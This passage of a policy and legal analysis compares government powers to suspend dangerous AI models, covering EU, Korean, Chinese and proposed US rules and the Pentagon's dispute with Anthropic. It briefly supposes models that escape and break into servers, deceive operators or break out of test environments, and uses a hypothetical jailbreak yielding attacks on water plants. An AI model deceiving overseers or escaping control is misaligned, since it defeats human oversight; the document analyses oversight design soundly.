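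The remedies differ for the same reason. A better privacy notice can fix a privacy breach without changing what the model can do, and protecting Italians' data requires blocking only Italian users. Blocking those users wouldn't stop someone abroad from using the water-plant model to attack a plant in Milan. A government that used privacy law against a dangerous model would have the same problem Lutnick had with export controls, where the legal reason for the order didn't match the danger.

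### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the science and technology minister can investigate a company suspected of breaking the Act and order it to stop or correct any violation found. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. If the water-plant company breached that duty, the minister could order it to stop or correct the breach.

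It is less clear whether the minister could take the whole model offline, because the order must target the violation. Disobeying it carries a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company can sue within 90 days of learning of an order. The order stays in force meanwhile, unless the court suspends it to prevent harm that would be hard to repair.

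China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning and order a correction, then suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under Article 20, the national internet regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

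The Chinese power covers much more than safety. The same Measures forbid content that harms the country's image or undermines the socialist system, so officials could suspend a chatbot for discussing politics as readily as for helping with an attack. A company can ask for an administrative review within 60 days or go to court within six months, but neither normally pauses the order. Chinese courts aren't independent of the Communist Party, so the right to appeal protects companies much less than it appears to.

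### Compared with the American proposals

The EU's main advantage over the US bills is that officials can intervene early and with mild measures. The Commission can test a model's internals and ask for a single safeguard without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent. A panel of scientists independent of developers can also raise an alarm, and EU courts can review an emergency order from the first day.

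The FRONTIER Act is much better on time limits than the EU rules, which give the Commission no deadline for answering an alert, finishing an evaluation or lifting an interim measure. A developer that had fixed its model could wait months for the Commission to agree, although it could ask a court to intervene.

The FRONTIER Act also clearly covers internal use, and the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain a way to shut a model down. The strongest measures in Article 93 of the EU AI Act affect only a model's availability on the market. If a European developer's unreleased model began breaking into other companies' servers, the Commission could ask the developer to reduce the risk, but only by relying on the contested view that the EU Act covers escaped models.

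The penalties also differ in kind. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would take 75 days to reach that sum, but it would keep growing for as long as the model stayed online. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Act has no prison penalty for executives at these companies.

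## The risks of giving one office the decision

An official who can take a dangerous model offline can also take down a harmless one to punish its developer, help a rival, extract promises that have nothing to do with safety, or suppress answers the government dislikes. The official can also leave a dangerous model online. The fullest American evidence on the punishment of developers comes from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which has led to two very different court rulings.

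### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, where weapons can kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was written without AI in mind.

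On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his two threats. The first was to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The second was to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats rested on conflicting views of Anthropic, as a danger to the military and as essential to it.

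Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement laws on 4 March. No American company had publicly received the label before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

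### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two places because challenges under each law go to a different court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for the company. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, two to one, on 25 September.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk, under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
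| Whether Anthropic fits | No, because it set its limits openly | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether the Pentagon had to hear Anthropic first | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because it had a legitimate need to act quickly |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

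To prove retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found the motive in the government's documents. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The four-page memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

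The evidence did not support the memo's security argument either. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a military operation, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it can't reach copies running on military systems. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, although the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Two days later, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

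The government's position is stronger than that memo suggests. A commander needs to know that software will work when troops depend on it. The Washington majority found that Claude's built-in limits had already stopped government users from completing some tasks, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a critical system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic's good intentions didn't change the result, because the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling. The majority also addressed retaliation, noting that the Pentagon had kept doing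 business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

Those are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that it could. They don't explain why a contractor should also have to stop using Claude in work for a private hospital. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed that part of Hegseth's order.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had meant deceptive or subversive manipulation, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a supply-chain risk. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as one.

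Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon, though other agencies can use Claude.

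### What the dispute means for a suspension power

The Washington ruling matters more than the California one for the FRONTIER Act, because only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to an emergency order, and it must follow the appeals court above it. Suppose the water-plant company's chief executive criticises the President on Monday and the Secretary of Commerce suspends its model on Friday. The company could cite the timing as evidence of retaliation. But a real safety problem makes retaliation much harder to prove, because the Secretary could point to the jailbreak and say that any company would have received the same order.

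A company that challenges such a decision in court may not get it paused quickly. In April an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

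The most useful protection is a record that officials must write before they decide. The FRONTIER Act is weak here because it lets the Secretary issue a provisional order and complete the full finding weeks later. Some delay is unavoidable in an emergency, but Congress could require the Secretary to preserve the evidence available on the first day and, in the final finding, to separate it from anything collected later.

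Congress should also bar officials from assessing the danger posed by a company they are in a dispute with. Michael was negotiating Anthropic's contract when he wrote the memo. The Pentagon's rules assigned such assessments to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over those for AI.

### Officials or executives

*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies, but that the larger problem is the government's power to punish them. In its view, that power has few clear limits, which puts protected speech at risk. The Washington ruling supports this argument, since it lets the Pentagon use a sabotage law against a company that openly stated its terms. The California ruling shows that some limits exist, but Anthropic needed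 six months and a large legal team to enforce them.

Others reply that company executives are no more accountable. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that judges must be able to review national-security decisions, but says "those most accountable to the American people", not profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war.

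Thayer writes about military contracts, where the government is the customer and can buy elsewhere. His argument is in some ways stronger for a public release, because the people who drink the city's water never agreed to the water-plant company's terms and can't vote out its chief executive. They can sue, but only after somebody has poisoned them. The chief executive also earns money each day the model stays online.

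Thayer has the better case for letting an official overrule a company, and Londono for restricting how the official does it. Voters can remove a president over a bad decision, but a company that the government has wrongly shut down may not survive until the next election.

### Favouring a rival

On the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. One of Anthropic's partners later switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These events show how quickly a government decision can move business to a rival. They don't prove that officials wanted to help OpenAI, since a buyer that drops one supplier needs another.

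A suspension would shift much more business between developers, because it would affect every customer of the suspended model and there are only a few leading developers. An official could help one of them without inventing a danger, by investigating jailbreaks of a competitor's model thoroughly and taking longer to investigate those of the favored developer's model.

Conflict-of-interest law covers part of the problem. A federal criminal statute bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so it would apply to a Secretary of Commerce who owned shares in a developer. The statute exempts the President and Vice President, and it doesn't cover political loyalty or gratitude to a donor.

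Comparing models is a better safeguard. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary should run the same test on the closest competing models and publish the results, with dangerous details removed. If three models fail and only one receives an order, the Secretary should have to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as that one model has far more users or that a company has already agreed to a fix. In the finding, the Secretary should also name whoever supplied the original evidence and disclose whether they compete with the developer, as Amazon did with Anthropic in June.

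This safeguard requires testing several models, which takes time, so it shouldn't delay a provisional order. The comparison may also show that more models should be restricted, which a developer that asked for equal treatment might not want.

### Concessions under threat

In his February ultimatum, Hegseth tried to change a contract by threatening a penalty. In June, Lutnick obtained computing power and other commitments from Anthropic while its best models were offline.

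The First Amendment limits how officials can use this power to pressure companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop dealing with a gun-rights group. It ruled unanimously that officials can't use threats of enforcement to make private companies punish speech the officials dislike. The rule covers informal threats as well as written orders, but it protects only speech. If an official demanded free computing power from an AI company in return for lifting an order, the demand might be improper without restricting what anybody says.

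Property law offers a closer comparison. The Supreme Court has held that a local government can't require a landowner to give up property in return for a building permit unless the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Courts have mostly applied the rule to land, so it may not protect an AI developer. Congress could write a similar rule into the statute. The Secretary could then demand better filters for industrial control software, but not unrelated research help.

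Any promise a developer makes to avoid or end an order should be in writing and go to Congress with the order. Officials should also log their calls with the company in a short note of who asked for what. That would make urgent conversations a little slower and more guarded, but the burden is small compared with a worldwide shutdown.

### Safety orders that restrict speech

A narrow order can still block a lot of legitimate speech. If the water-plant company had to refuse every question about industrial control software, a journalist couldn't use the model to investigate why the city's plants were so vulnerable, and an engineer couldn't use it to help write a safety manual.

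An official might also use a safety order to suppress opinions. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order covers government purchases, where officials have more freedom to choose. If a suspension power used the same standard, an official could decide what any chatbot available to Americans may say about politics.

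The FRONTIER Act gives some protection against orders based on a model's viewpoint, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, not offensive or mistaken opinions. A Secretary who called a chatbot's political answers a catastrophic risk would probably lose in court. But a provisional order could keep the model offline for up to 45 days before the company could bring most claims. An express ban on viewpoint-based orders would help if the company could enforce it in court from the first day.

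Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer of an open-weight model could cite that ruling, but people can read source code and learn from it, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Users have a separate argument, because the First Amendment also protects their right to receive information.

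Even if a model's answers are speech, the government can restrict instructions that help somebody commit a specific crime. An order that blocks working attack code would probably survive a court challenge, but one that blocks everything the model says about water treatment plants would be much harder to defend. A judge would ask why the Secretary hadn't chosen a narrower order.

The government's reason is also weaker if the information is available elsewhere. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A developer could make the same argument about a jailbreak that works just as well on a rival's model.

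### Giving a different reason for the same order

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would prevent some of these abuses, because it makes the emergency procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official can avoid the clause by giving a different reason. The Pentagon said that its contractors couldn't rely on Claude, a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk, so the clause wouldn't have stopped the designation. The two court rulings also show how a second law can help the government, which lost under one statute but kept Claude out of military work under another.

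The exclusivity clause also has a gap that could let an official with weaker evidence use a less restrained power. The clause applies only when the official claims that the danger is catastrophic and imminent. Suppose the Secretary thinks the water-plant jailbreak could cause $200 million of damage. That is below the Act's $1 billion threshold, so the Secretary can't use the emergency power. But the exclusivity clause doesn't apply either, so the Secretary could try export controls, which require no hearing and have no expiry date.

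A court might recognize a false reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that he had contrived it. Lin relied on that decision. She treated Michael's "very close" email, which the government had left out of its official record, as further evidence of bad faith.

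Judges usually stay within the record that officials give them, and Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary review. The FRONTIER Act would at least create a lawsuit in which a developer could argue that the stated reason was false, but it doesn't specify what evidence the developer could demand. Without access to officials' messages, a developer who suspected the reason was false would often have no proof that it was.

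Congress could close most of the gap by defining the clause by what an order does. Any order that takes a frontier model away from the general public because of what it can do, or because its safeguards fail, should have to follow the Act, whatever the size of the danger. The bill could list exceptions, such as sanctions, copyright judgments and the government's own purchases. It would also need to allow narrow orders for smaller dangers, or officials would have no lawful way to deal with them.

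Congress can probably bind the President in this way. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who ignored an explicit statute would be in a weaker legal position than Truman, except on matters the Constitution gives to the President alone, such as commanding the armed forces. That exception could cover which models the military uses, but probably not which models a school may use.

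### What Congress and the public would learn

Four congressional committees would receive a copy of an emergency order within three days, along with the reasons and any technical assessment. A notice explaining why the order ended would follow within seven days of its end. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary's twice-yearly reports would also cover changes to the test methods.

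In the Pentagon case, Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent the committees six identical letters that didn't discuss any such measures. The government later argued that the omission was harmless, partly because Congress hadn't asked for more. A FRONTIER Act notice could fail in the same way, because the order stays in effect even if the notice is empty or late. Congress could make a provisional order lapse if the committees don't receive its factual basis within a week.

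Even a well-informed Congress can't easily cancel an order. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has been unconstitutional for one or both chambers to overturn an official's decision by a simple vote. Congress would have to pass a new law, which the President could veto. Its practical tools are hearings, budgets and publicity, which all work slowly compared with a 45-day order.

The public would learn less, because the Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals, and decisions to lift an order, and must describe and justify any redactions. But the bill sets no deadline for publication and doesn't require the Secretary to publish refusals to lift an order. If the water-plant company proved that its fix worked and the Secretary still refused to lift the order, outsiders might never learn why.

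Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of the jailbreak would teach people how to use it. The Secretary could still publish the model's name, the kind of danger, the restrictions and the expiry date within a day. Customers will notice that the model is gone even without an announcement. The Secretary could publish a fuller account once the company has fixed the flaw.

### When the official does nothing

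Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order. If an IVO reported that the water-plant attacks work and that a criminal group has them, and the Secretary ignored the report, nobody could make the Secretary act.

Courts rarely help when an office declines to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but not one that the statute says it "may" take. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court ruled that two states had no standing (the right to sue) to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. A state that wanted the water-plant model offline would probably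 face the same objection.

Changing "may" to "must" wouldn't help much. The duty would begin only after the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, so a reluctant Secretary could avoid that duty by never making the finding.

A duty to answer each IVO referral in writing within a few days would be easier to enforce, because a court could hold the Secretary to the deadline without deciding how dangerous the model is. The Supreme Court set a precedent in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when it made the Environmental Protection Agency reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars because the agency's reasons had little to do with the statute. To avoid the problem in the *Texas* case, Congress should say who may sue, such as the IVO that made the referral or the operator of a threatened plant.

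The Secretary's written answer can still be a bad one, and an attack might be over before a court decides a lawsuit. For the most serious cases, the law needs a second official who can act. If the Secretary missed the deadline or refused, a state attorney general could ask the federal court in Washington to suspend the model for a week. Politically ambitious attorneys general might overuse this power, so they should be able to use it only after a licensed assessor has found an imminent danger, and the judge should have to agree.

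The threat of publicity may matter more in practice. If the law required the number of unanswered referrals to be published every month, a Secretary who ignored one would know that journalists would ask about it after a disaster.

### The President's power to dismiss

An official whom the President couldn't dismiss would be freer to refuse an unjustified order and to issue a justified one. The Supreme Court has made it very hard to give an official that protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down a rule that the President could dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency only for serious failings. It struck down a similar rule for the head of the housing finance regulator in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Both agencies had a single director, which is also the simplest design for an AI regulator.

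Giving the decision to a board is no longer a safe alternative. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals in court, even though Congress had protected them from dismissal without cause. A drafter should assume that the President can remove whoever signs an order to suspend or limit a model.

Congress could require the President to explain a dismissal, which would make an improper one more visible but wouldn't prevent it. Congress already requires a president to give 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

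The better response to these risks is to place some decisions outside the executive branch. A president can't dismiss the judge who extends an order or the private assessor who reports a danger. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could review every order after it ends and every referral the Secretary turned down.

### Models that only the government can use

Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same announcement, told it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, after Lin temporarily blocked the ban, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, the company's most capable model at the time. An agency's willingness to keep using a product is evidence of how dangerous it believes the product to be, even though replacing software takes time and Mythos was useful for finding security flaws.

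A FRONTIER Act order could create the same situation on purpose. The Secretary could withdraw the water-plant model from the public but exempt federal agencies, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk already excludes lawful federal activity. This may be sensible, because government security teams could use the model to find and repair the plants' weak points before criminals reach them, and a few hundred vetted staff are easier to monitor than millions of customers.

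Agencies that keep their access during a suspension have less reason to push for restoring the public's access quickly. An intelligence agency might even prefer a long suspension, because it would have an excellent hacking tool that its targets couldn't use to defend themselves. The Secretary would hear from that agency every week but might never hear from a software company that had lost access.

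Whether the government may keep using the model should depend on the reason for the order. If the danger comes from criminals misusing the model, restricting it to trusted users makes sense, and those users should include the water plants' own engineers as well as federal staff. If the model has been deceiving its operators or breaking out of test environments, restricting it to government users doesn't make it safe, so agencies should have to stop using it too, unless the Secretary separately finds that a particular use is necessary and properly isolated.

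The notice to Congress should list every agency that keeps access, what it uses the model for and when its access ends. If an agency asks for an extension, the Secretary should have to explain why vetted private defenders can't have the same access.
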